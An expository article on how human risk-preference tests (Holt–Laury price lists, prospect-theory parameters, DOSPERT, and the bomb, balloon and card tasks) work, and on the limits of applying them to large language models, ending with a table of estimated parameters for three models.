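# Human risk-preference tests applied to large language models, and their limits

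## How risk preference is measured in people

Risk preference is how much expected gain a decision-maker gives up to avoid uncertainty (risk aversion) or to get it (risk seeking). A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only the expected gain. Economists need risk preference to explain insurance, investment and bidding at auctions. Psychologists study it alongside gambling, drug use and other behaviour that can cause harm. Between them they have developed many tests, most of which are questionnaires, choices between gambles or short laboratory games played for money.

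Since about 2022, researchers have given these tests to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to describe the model itself, while others want to use it as a stand-in for people of a stated age, income or country. In both cases, the scores are in units that economists and psychologists devised for humans, and a figure such as "r = 0.5" is hard to interpret without knowing the theory behind it.

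### Expected value, utility and the certainty equivalent

In this literature, a lottery is any option with stated payoffs and stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. A token is whatever unit of money the experimenter pays in. A lottery's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In this example it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens, which is about what a person would average per round after playing many times.

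A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that she values exactly as much as the lottery. If she would swap the lottery for 7 tokens but not for 6, her certainty equivalent is between 6 and 7. She is risk averse, because she would give up at least 3 tokens of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, so it is positive for a risk-averse person and negative for a risk-seeking one. Some papers subtract in the other order, so readers need to check the sign convention each time.

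Expected utility theory explains the gap by separating an amount of money from what it is worth to its owner. The theory goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized it in 1944. A utility function u(x) assigns a number to every payoff x. The decision-maker weights those numbers by the probabilities, U = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), and picks the option with the highest total. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) interpret the shape of u in the usual way, with a concave function producing risk-averse choices and a convex one producing risk-taking. When u is concave, the second ten tokens add less utility than the first ten, so half a chance of twenty is worth less than ten for certain.

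To get from choices to a single number, researchers usually assume a particular curve. The most common is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

The CRRA coefficient r is zero for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. (At r = 1 the natural logarithm takes the formula's place.) For the 20-token lottery, the certainty equivalent c is the amount whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. The divisor 1−r cancels, the zero payoff contributes nothing, and what remains is

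c^(1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r), so c = 20 × 0.5^(1/(1−r))

At r = 0 the formula gives a certainty equivalent of 10 tokens, the lottery's expected value. At r = 0.2 it gives about 8.4, a risk premium of 1.6. At r = 0.5 it gives 5, so a person with this value would give up half the expected value for certainty. At r = 0.8 it gives about 0.6, and at r = −0.5 it gives 12.6. The formula holds only below r = 1. At r = 1 and above, the utility of getting nothing is minus infinity and the certainty equivalent drops to zero, so a lottery with a zero payoff cannot be used to distinguish a very cautious person from an extremely cautious one.

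"Constant relative" means that the certainty equivalent changes in proportion to the payoffs. At r = 0.5, a 50% chance of 20 tokens is worth 5 tokens, and a 50% chance of 200 is worth 50. Under CRRA, a person who prefers one lottery to another at small stakes therefore has the same preference when all the payoffs are scaled up by the same factor, and experimenters can test whether people behave this way.

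### The Holt–Laury price list

Asking people to price a lottery is the obvious way to find their certainty equivalent, but they set a higher price when selling the lottery than when buying it, so they look risk seeking as sellers and risk averse as buyers. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, avoided prices for this reason and used a multiple price list, which became a standard instrument. The list is a table in which participants choose between options A and B in each row, with one option improving row by row. The payoffs stay the same throughout, and only the chance of getting the higher one changes.

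| Row | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of $2.00, 90% of $1.60 | 10% of $3.85, 90% of $0.10 | $1.17 |
| 2 | 20% of $2.00, 80% of $1.60 | 20% of $3.85, 80% of $0.10 | $0.83 |
| 3 | 30% of $2.00, 70% of $1.60 | 30% of $3.85, 70% of $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 40% of $2.00, 60% of $1.60 | 40% of $3.85, 60% of $0.10 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 50% of $2.00, 50% of $1.60 | 50% of $3.85, 50% of $0.10 | −$0.18 |
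| 6 | 60% of $2.00, 40% of $1.60 | 60% of $3.85, 40% of $0.10 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 70% of $2.00, 30% of $1.60 | 70% of $3.85, 30% of $0.10 | −$0.85 |
| 8 | 80% of $2.00, 20% of $1.60 | 80% of $3.85, 20% of $0.10 | −$1.18 |
| 9 | 90% of $2.00, 10% of $1.60 | 90% of $3.85, 10% of $0.10 | −$1.52 |
| 10 | $2.00 for certain | $3.85 for certain | −$1.85 |

Option A is the safe one because its two payoffs are close together. In row 4, A has an expected value of $1.76 and B has $1.60; in row 5, A has $1.80 and B has just under $1.98. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A in the first four rows and B from row 5 on. A risk-averse person switches later, and a risk-seeking person switches earlier. Everyone should have switched by row 10, where B pays more with certainty, so a participant who still chooses A has probably misread the table.

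The number of safe choices implies a range for r, and Holt and Laury gave each range a label. The last two columns of the table below show the share of participants in each range at the original payoffs and at payoffs twenty times as high, both paid in cash.

| Safe choices | CRRA coefficient r | Label | Original payoffs | 20 times the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving | 1% | 1% |
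| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed | 1% | 6% |

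About two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse even with less than $4 at stake. Their central estimate of r was 0.3 to 0.5. The 20-token lottery would be worth about 7.4 tokens to someone with an r of 0.3 and 5 tokens to someone with an r of 0.5.

Holt and Laury also varied whether the money was real. The participants, students and some faculty at three American universities, averaged 5.2 safe choices at the original payoffs. With payoffs twenty times as high, they averaged 6.0 when the cash was real and 4.9 when it was hypothetical. At ninety times, where the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9, they averaged 7.2 with real cash and 5.3 with hypothetical. Of the 93 people who faced the twentyfold list both ways, 44 were more cautious with real money, 7 were less cautious, and the rest did not change. The sessions at fifty and ninety times the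 payoffs had only 19 and 18 participants. The hypothetical list always came before the real one, but groups that saw only one of the two twentyfold lists showed no sign that the order mattered. Holt and Laury concluded that people who face a hypothetical choice cannot imagine how they would act with a lot of money at stake, and that they underestimate how far they would go to avoid the risk.

The shift with real stakes also contradicts CRRA, which predicts the same number of safe choices at any scale. An alternative curve, constant absolute risk aversion, overstates the shift. When fitted to the small payoffs, it predicts nine safe choices at twenty times the stakes, where people made six. Holt and Laury had to combine the two curves to fit behaviour from a few dollars to a few hundred. A CRRA coefficient still summarises choices at one level of stakes fairly well, but applying it to another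 level, or comparing it with a coefficient from a different instrument, is less reliable.

People also make mistakes. In the first low-payoff list, 28 of 212 participants went back to A after choosing B, which no value of r can explain. Holt and Laury counted safe choices for all participants, including these. A more general remedy is to treat choice as partly random. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the probability of taking the risky option is 1/(1 + e^(−β·D)), where D is the expected utility of the risky option minus that of the safe one. When β is large, even small differences in utility determine the choice, and when β is near zero, both options are about equally likely to be chosen. Fitting software returns a value of r in either case, so Wang and colleagues insist on checking that the fitted curve predicts the choices well before interpreting its shape.

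### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain choices that expected utility theory fails to predict. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and do not weigh probabilities at face value. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) represents the theory's three parts with one parameter each, in a form that economists had earlier used in Vietnam.

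The first is a curved value function. For a gain x,

v(x) = x^(1−σ)

Here σ does the work that r does in CRRA: above zero it means risk aversion over gains, below zero risk seeking.

Loss aversion comes in through a multiplier λ on the value of a loss of size x:

v(−x) = −λ·x^(1−σ)

Suppose a coin toss wins 20 tokens or loses 10, for an expected gain of 5. A person with σ = 0 and λ = 2 is indifferent to playing, because the weighted gain (0.5 × 20) equals the weighted loss (0.5 × 2 × 10). If her λ is any higher, she refuses, even though her value function is straight within gains and within losses. If σ is above zero, the value function curves and the curve is mirrored below zero, so she is risk averse when choosing among gains and risk seeking when choosing among losses.

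The remaining part is probability weighting. A stated probability p enters the decision as

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]

With α = 1, the weight equals the probability. With α below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. At α = 0.7, a 5% chance is weighted as about 12% and a 95% chance as about 88%. The 50% chance in the 20-token lottery is weighted as about 46%, so even someone with a linear value function would sell the lottery for 9.2 tokens. When λ and α are both 1, the model reduces to expected utility theory.

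A single price list cannot separate the parameters, because several of them can produce the same cautious choice. For example, a person with σ = 0 and α = 0.5 has no curvature and only distorts the odds. She makes five safe choices on the Holt–Laury list, which counts as slightly risk averse in the table above. The design that Jia and colleagues adopted therefore has three lists. Two contain only gains, and the rows at which a participant switches give inequalities that σ and α must satisfy together. The third adds losses and is used to estimate λ. Each estimate is the midpoint of the range of values consistent with the participant's choices, so the spacing of the rows limits its precision.

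### Questionnaires

Self-report is quicker and cheaper than lottery choices, which require money if they are to be taken seriously. The best-known questionnaire is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, whose current short form Ann-Renée Blais and Elke Weber published in 2006. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each of thirty activities, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income on a race. The activities cover ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational, and social risks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used DOSPERT to test language models alongside a general personality inventory because its items directly concern willingness to engage in risky activities.

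Respondents also rate, on a separate scale, how risky each activity seems to them. A mountaineer who would gladly climb an ice face may love danger, or may think that with her training there is little of it, and researchers need this second rating to tell which. Blais and Weber examine how a person's willingness changes as perceived risk rises, and use the term "risk attitude" only for that relation. They score the five areas separately because a person who bets heavily may be careful about her health.

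The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, measures risk preference with a single question. Respondents rate themselves from 0 to 10 on whether they are generally "fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them. Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *The "bomb" risk elicitation task*, used this question in the laboratory and cite earlier work in which it served as a cheap substitute for paid lotteries, though it explained only about 6% of the variation in lottery choices. The Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues ran in 76 countries in 2012, combines a closely related question, also answered from 0 to 10, with a short series of hypothetical choices between a lottery and a sure amount. When researchers ask a model to answer as a person from a particular country, they often compare its answers with this survey's country averages.

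### Three behavioural tasks

Behavioural tasks measure risk-taking by what people do. In the three tasks below, a player decides how far to go in collecting rewards, and by going further she may lose what she has collected or more. The tasks differ in whether she knows the odds.

In Crosetto and Filippin's **bomb task**, a player sees a square of 100 boxes, one of which contains a bomb, and decides how many to collect. In their main version, each box earns 10 euro cents, but the player gets nothing if one of the collected boxes contains the bomb. The number of boxes collected, k, measures risk-taking, and players are told that the chance of losing everything is k in 100. The expected value is proportional to k × (100 − k), which is highest at 50, so a risk-neutral player collects 50 boxes. For a player with CRRA utility and coefficient r, the best number is 100 × (1−r)/(2−r), or about 44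 boxes at r = 0.2 and 33 at r = 0.5. In the original paper, r is the exponent of the utility function, so 0.85 there corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of 0.15.

The 0.15 was the average in the laboratory in Jena, where 269 players of the main version collected between 46 and 47 boxes on average. Just over half stopped before 50, about 15% stopped at exactly 50, and a third went beyond. The boxes disappear one per second until the player presses a stop button. The computer draws the bomb's position only afterwards, so the task always records how many boxes the player chose to collect. The task is also easy to follow. Fewer than 1% of the players made a senseless choice such as collecting all 100 boxes, while 17% of the people who took the Holt–Laury list in the same laboratory switched back and forth.

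No option in the task guarantees a positive sum, so players have no obvious amount to fear losing. Crosetto and Filippin therefore argue that the task measures risk aversion separately from loss aversion. Men and women collected almost the same number of boxes. In another version, the experimenters put €2.50 on each player's desk and described the results as losses or gains from that sum. The average number of boxes collected barely changed, but women now stopped sooner than men. This difference was not significant at conventional levels in the full sample, so the evidence that women differ from men in loss aversion but not in risk aversion is suggestive at best.

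Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART) in 2002. The player pumps up a balloon on a screen, and every pump adds 5 cents to a temporary account. She can stop at any point and bank the money, but she loses it if the balloon bursts first. In the original study, each player had 90 balloons, one at a time, in three colours. A blue balloon could burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th with equal probability, a yellow one within 32 pumps and an orange one within 8. The experimenters told the players none of this, so the players had to learn the odds from the balloons that burst.

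Researchers usually measure risk-taking in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Lejuez and colleagues found that this average correlated with scores on questionnaires about risk-related traits and with self-reported behaviour such as drug use. For that reason, *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) uses the task to measure risk-taking in its set of psychology experiments for language models.

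Apart from the hidden odds, a blue balloon is the bomb task with 128 boxes, and a risk-neutral player who knew the odds should aim for 64 pumps. Players in the original study, who did not know the odds, averaged about 28. If they had known them, that average would imply an r of about 0.72, which is strong risk aversion, but a player who overestimates the chance of a burst will stop early whatever her risk preference. Up to the 64th pump, going on is both riskier and better on average, so a high score may reflect either a taste for risk or a good grasp of the game. Leaving out burst balloons also biases the average downwards, because the balloons a player pumps most are the most likely to burst. Some researchers avoid this bias by having players choose a number of pumps in advance.

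**The Columbia Card Task.** Bernd Figner and colleagues (2009) gave players 32 face-down cards, of which 1, 2 or 3 were loss cards and the rest were gain cards. Before each round, the player learns the number of loss cards, how many points a gain card adds (10, 20 or 30) and how many a loss card subtracts (250, 500 or 750). She turns over as many cards as she likes, but a loss card ends the round. The number of cards turned over is the measure of risk-taking. As in the bomb task, the player knows the odds, and she can calculate the risk of the next card by dividing the number of loss cards by the number of cards still face down.

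Changing the three figures from round to round helps show whether a player is cautious or just not using the information, which a single score can't distinguish. With one loss card, gains of 30 points and a loss of 250, a risk-neutral player turns 23 cards. With three loss cards, gains of 10 and a loss of 750, she turns none, because she would lose an average of 61 points on the first card. A player who turns about ten cards in both rounds is ignoring the information, and it would be a mistake to call her moderately cautious based on her average.

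The task has two versions. In the "cold" version, the player says in advance how many cards she wants to turn and sees no results until the end. In the "hot" version, she turns them one by one and sees each result immediately, which makes the decision more emotional. A loss card in the hot version could end the round before she chose to stop, as a burst does in the balloon task, so experimenters often arrange for the loss cards to come up last in most rounds. This shows where each player would have stopped, but the odds the experimenters gave her are no longer true.

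## What the tests assume when a language model takes them

A language model can fill in the Holt–Laury list, and researchers can compute r from its choices with the usual formulas, as they do for a person. What that value means depends on what the researcher wants to know and on assumptions that experimenters seldom have to state for human subjects.

### Two uses of the same test

Some researchers want to measure the model's own choices. A company that plans to let a model manage its servers, for example, would like to know beforehand how much risk the model will take. A test is useful for this purpose if its scores predict what the model does outside the test. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) name two requirements, neither of which involves resemblance to people. The first is stability, which means that the choices stay the same when the experimenter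 repeats the test or changes irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. The second is consistency, which means that the model shows a similar risk preference across different stakes, domains and kinds of task. Inconsistency limits what a test with small bets can predict, though it can be sensible, since a model may have good reason to take fewer risks with a patient's health than with a small bet.

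Other researchers use the model to simulate people by adding a persona prompt, which instructs it to answer as a described person, such as a retired teacher in Portugal. The simulation succeeds if its answers match those of real people who fit the description in their average, their spread, and the correlations between them. A match is stronger evidence when the model cannot have seen the human results in training. The researcher must also decide which human answers to match. Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when large payoffs were real than when they were hypothetical, so a simulation that matched the hypothetical choices would understate how cautious people are when large payoffs are real.

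Success at one use is no evidence of success at the other. A model that always picks the higher expected value is easy to predict but a poor stand-in for people, most of whom are risk averse on the Holt–Laury list. A model may also give convincing test answers as a Portuguese teacher yet behave quite differently in other tasks, with or without the persona. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave demographic personas to eight open models. The models' answers to questionnaires on values and personality shifted as human data would suggest, but the probabilities they assigned to different replies to everyday user queries did not.

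Papers often mix the two uses, partly because it is unclear how many respondents a model is. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different person. Psychologists check a test with statistics that need variation between respondents, and one model answering the same question a hundred times may provide almost none. Researchers therefore add personas to create variation, even when they want to know about the model itself. But a correlation across a hundred personas shows how the model changes its answers with the description, not how its own choices relate to one another.

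### From a lottery answer to an agent's action

Suppose a model prefers 8 tokens for certain to a 50% chance of 20, which makes it risk averse. The company with the servers concludes that the same model, working as an agent (taking a series of actions and receiving their results), will back up a database before changing it. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The payoff matters to the subject.
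2. The answer reflects a preference and not only arithmetic.
3. A test item measures the same thing in models as in people.
4. Risk preference can be told apart from how much more of the good is worth.
5. The preference carries over to actions whose odds and payoffs nobody has stated.

### Payoffs that nobody receives

A language model doesn't receive the money from a lottery it picks, and couldn't spend it. All its choices are hypothetical, and even in people such choices are a poor guide to behaviour at high stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues used abstract tokens in some experiments because dollars may mean nothing to a model and may also lead it to draw on training text about how humans treat money. In other experiments they told the model that its tokens would determine how much computing power it received. This adds a consequence to the prompt, but the model has no evidence of that consequence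 beyond the statement itself.

The best reply to the objection that a model has nothing at stake is that prediction requires only regular behaviour. A chess program gains nothing from winning, yet someone who has studied its games can predict its openings. If a model that refuses gambles in a test also avoids risky shortcuts in real tasks, the test is useful whether or not the payoffs matter to the model. People don't need payment to answer consistently either, since unpaid questionnaires give steadier results than paid tasks. When a model works as an agent, the payoff usually goes to the user anyway.

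However, this reply removes the basis for generalising beyond the test. Expected utility theory lets a researcher predict one lottery choice from another because it assumes that the same utility function explains both. Without that assumption, a fitted r only summarises the choices in the test, and any extension to larger stakes or different tasks needs its own evidence.

### Preference or arithmetic

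Choosing between two lotteries with stated odds is also an arithmetic exercise. A model trained heavily in mathematics may calculate both expected values and pick the larger, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect this is why newer models come out close to risk neutral. The model's choice may then reveal little about what it does when the odds and payoffs aren't given. A subject who miscalculates can also look cautious or bold without being either.

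Human scores on risk-preference tests can also depend partly on skill. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) examined two large data sets. On questionnaires, people with better numeracy and working memory reported slightly more tolerance for risk. On behavioural tasks, these abilities did not correlate with risk tolerance on average, but the results differed widely from task to task. A difference in scores between two people, or two models, may therefore come partly from skill, and how much depends on the task.

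An economist can define a preference as just a pattern of choices. By that definition, an agent that always takes the larger expected value is risk neutral, and an investor who wants a risk-neutral agent need not care how it reaches its choices. But the definition does not show that the pattern will persist when the agent lacks the information to calculate expected values. To separate preferences from miscalculations, experimenters can make the arithmetic harder or easier without changing the lotteries. A pattern caused by miscalculation should then change, unlike one that reflects a preference.

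### Measurement invariance

A person who rates her willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10 can base that rating on things she has done. A model has no driving record or savings to draw on, so its 7 may come from something quite different. Psychologists face a milder form of this problem whenever they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new age group, and they deal with it by testing for measurement invariance. A test is invariant if respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of their group.

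Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, express the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer responds to the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline and εᵢ is noise. For a group g, such as language models, invariance requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of answers. Once the level of the trait is known, knowing the group adds no information.

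Suppose that models rate themselves two points lower than equally willing people because their training discourages answers that sound reckless. The baseline α then differs between the groups, and a researcher who compares averages will wrongly conclude that models are more cautious, although she may still rank the models correctly against each other. If the loadings also differ, a one-point gap between two models doesn't represent the same difference in willingness as a one-point gap between two people. Psychologists therefore test for several grades of invariance. Metric invariance requires equal loadings, scalar invariance also requires equal baselines, and a stricter grade adds equal noise.

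In 2023, Sühr and colleagues tested personality questionnaires for invariance using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, models that have long since been replaced. The questionnaires cover the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, and include reversed items, so an extravert should agree that she is outgoing and disagree that she is reserved. The first experiment measured how far respondents agreed with both an item and its reverse. On a scale where a consistent respondent scores 0 and one who fully agrees with everything scores 4, a sample of about a million people averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

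The second experiment used factor analysis, which infers the traits that might produce the correlations between items. Each model completed a 60-item questionnaire under 100 personas. In human data, the items form five blocks, one per trait, and the reversed items in each block correlate negatively with the rest. No model's answers formed these blocks.

Sühr and colleagues then measured how well the five-trait structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. Among models given personas, GPT-4 had the best fit, at 0.58. People reached only 0.71, on a related questionnaire, so the simple structure fits humans badly too. A finer structure with three sub-traits per trait separates the groups better, at 0.90 for people and at most 0.61 for the models. Sühr and colleagues could not run the formal test of invariance, which fits one structure to both groups at once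 and requires equal loadings, because no model's answers fitted well enough on their own. Yet GPT-4 scored 0.90 or higher on a standard reliability statistic, which researchers could mistake for evidence that the questionnaire worked.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) treats factor analysis as an unsuitable check because the method needs random variation between individuals, which prompts do not create. Its exploratory factor analysis of 13 models found more human-like structure in the larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The poor fit in 2023 may therefore reflect the personas or the weakness of the models, and newer models might do better.

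Lotteries, which Sühr and colleagues did not test, also leave less room for interpretation than personality items do. A 50% chance of 20 tokens means the same to any reader who understands percentages. Even so, a human-looking average on a price list proves little, because a respondent who tosses a coin in every row of the Holt–Laury list makes five safe choices on average, almost the same as Holt and Laury's participants at the original payoffs. *Position* makes the same point about personality scores: someone who gives the same answer to every item scores near the human average because the reversed items cancel the rest.

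How much a failure of invariance matters depends on what the test is used for. It undermines a claim that a model is more cautious than the average German. A company that only wants to know which of two models takes more risks doesn't need to compare them with people, provided that the test works the same way in both models and predicts what they do.

### Risk aversion or no use for more

In expected utility theory, a concave utility function represents both risk aversion and the declining value of additional units. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that these are different. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a chance of a large one may dislike the risk, or may have no use for the large sum.

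Mistaking a limit on useful resources for risk aversion can lead to a wrong prediction. For example, an agent might need 12 processors for a job, get no benefit from more, and be indifferent to risk. It values a 50% chance of 20 processors at 0.5 × 12 = 6, so it would rather have a sure 8. A researcher who measured that certainty equivalent of 6 and assumed CRRA utility would report an r of about 0.42, which Holt and Laury would label risk averse. From that r, she would predict that the agent values a 50% chance of 10 processors at 3 and prefers a sure 4. But the agent would take the gamble, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to it because it can use all 10 processors.

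Tokens with no use outside the experiment partly avoid this problem, because they serve no purpose for which a subject could have enough of them. Mikaelson and colleagues add that if a model maximises the expected amount of a good, and there is no reason to think that each additional unit is worth more to it than the last, the model is probably risk neutral. That helps with models that choose neutrally, but when a model chooses cautiously, the researcher cannot tell from its lottery answers whether it is averse to risk or values each additional unit less, and needs separate evidence of what it does with different sure amounts.

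### Actions without stated odds

Nobody tells the agent with the database how often a change fails or how much harm losing a table would do. It has to notice the danger, estimate it and weigh it against the delay of making a backup. An agent may skip the backup because it accepts the risk, or because it never considered that anything could go wrong. A lottery score can only help predict how the agent handles risks it knows about. That the agent knows the risks is probably the weakest of the five assumptions. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that lottery answers will predict behaviour in such settings. All their gambles had even odds, whereas many decisions that worry safety researchers involve a small chance of a very bad outcome.

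The usual remedy is to make the test more like the decision it is meant to predict. VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* advises economists to choose a procedure as similar as possible to the decision they are studying, and ideally to use at least two procedures. Psychological questionnaires also predict behaviour better when they are specific. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific human behaviours above about 0.20, while a stated intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. Specific questions can also predict what models do, but only under some conditions. A test for the company's agent would therefore work better if it described databases and backups instead of tokens, though it would be less informative about anything else the agent might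 do.

### How well the tests predict in people

These premises are less well supported in humans than the tests' long use might suggest. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures included questionnaires, behavioural tasks (most of them for money) and reports of how often people smoked, drank or gambled. Self-reports and behavioural tasks had an average correlation of only 0.06. When two tests correlate at 0.06, one explains less than half a percent of the variation in the other.

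Paid tasks also gave conflicting results. When the same 1,507 people took six of them, every participant counted as risk averse in the balloon task, while 79% counted as risk seeking in the Columbia Card Task. Only 13% fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six. The tasks ranked participants differently too, and correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) later combined data on 358 measures. They found somewhat higher agreement within each kind of measure, but again very little between kinds.

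| Measures compared | Mean correlation, Frey and colleagues | Mean correlation, Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Reported frequencies with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Self-reports with behavioural tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Self-reports with reported frequencies | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
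| Behavioural tasks with reported frequencies | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

Noise explains some of this, but not most of it. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average reliability of self-reports at 0.61 and that of behavioural tasks at 0.25. With those reliabilities, a questionnaire and a task that measured the same trait would correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, which is several times what researchers observe. Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for unreliability, and the gap between self-reports and tasks remained. They also found a general factor of risk preference, a single dimension behind many of the questionnaires and reported habits. Scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 over six months among the 109 people who were retested, but the factor explained little or none of people's behaviour in the tasks.

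Tests that agree with each other do not necessarily predict what people do in their own lives. In *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) examined this with a representative panel of the Dutch population. Laboratory measures of risk attitude were related to risky financial decisions in the laboratory, and simple measures did better than the most complex ones. But the measures were not related to the financial, health and employment risks that participants took outside the laboratory. They concluded that the measures are valid in closely related settings and less so in remote ones.

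People's questionnaire answers correlate only weakly with their actions (0.06), so a weak link in a model does not by itself distinguish it from people. Models need not match that figure, because the human correlations show whether people who call themselves bold also act more boldly than others, while studies of a single model usually compare its answers across prompts, personas or sampling settings. A model that always maximised expected value would show no variation, and so no correlation, although its choices would be perfectly predictable.

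Comparing models with people in the same setting is more informative. For Song and colleagues' everyday user queries, people filled in two of the questionnaires and rated how closely each possible reply matched their own thinking. People's questionnaire profiles predicted their ratings. The models' questionnaire profiles agreed only weakly with their reply probabilities, and for several models the agreement on personality was negative. This is better evidence of a real difference between models and people. However, the people were rating replies, not acting, so their profiles may have predicted their ratings partly because both were self-reports.

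## Lottery experiments on models answering as themselves

The simplest experiments show a model options with stated payoffs and odds, give it no persona, and record what it chooses over many repetitions. Binz and Schulz (2023) were among the first to treat a language model as a participant in psychology experiments, using GPT-3, which is now of historical interest only. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists the Linda problem and the Cognitive Reflection Test as that study's representative tasks. The Linda problem asks whether a woman described as politically active is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, though it can't be more likely than the first. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

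Both tasks have correct solutions, so they reveal reasoning errors rather than risk preference. Textbooks also reprint them often, so a model may have seen the questions and their answers in training. The same may be true of many later lottery experiments.

### From switching rows to three parameters

Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all since replaced, with three price lists they adapted from Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen.

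- List 1 has 14 rows. Option A pays 20 with a 30% chance and otherwise 5. Option B pays a prize with a 10% chance and otherwise 2, and the prize rises from 34 in the first row to 850 in the last.
- List 2 also has 14 rows. Option A pays 20 with a 90% chance and otherwise 15. Option B pays a prize with a 70% chance and otherwise 2, and the prize rises from 27 to 65.
- List 3 has seven rows of coin tosses that can lose money. In the first row, A wins 12 or loses 2, and B wins 15 or loses 10. Further down, A gets worse and B's loss shrinks.

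For each list, the model names the last row in which it wants A. If that is row n, then A must be worth more to it than B in row n and less in row n + 1. For gains, Jia and colleagues value an option that pays x with probability p, and otherwise a smaller amount y, as

v(y) + w(p)·(v(x) − v(y))

where v is the value function with curvature σ, and w is the probability weighting function with parameter α. The first two lists can separate σ from α because the two parameters affect the switching rows differently, as three hypothetical respondents show.

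| Respondent | Last A row, list 1 | Last A row, list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral (σ = 0, α = 1) | 7 | 1 |
| Curved value function (σ = 0.5, α = 1) | 11 | 6 |
| Distorted odds (σ = 0, α = 0.7) | 4 | 3 |

Utility curvature delays the switch on lists 1 and 2. Overweighting the 10% chance brings it forward on list 1, and underweighting the 70% chance delays it on list 2. With σ fixed, the switch on list 3 gives a range for the loss aversion parameter λ.

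Jia and colleagues ran the three lists 300 times per model, treating each run as one conversation with one human subject. They told the model to answer with the row number and not to explain. The table gives the average estimates, first without a description of a person and then with one.

| | σ, no description | σ, with description | α, no description | α, with description | λ, no description | λ, with description |
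|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 6.32 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 2.72 |
| Human sample | 0.48 | – | 0.69 | – | 3.47 | – |

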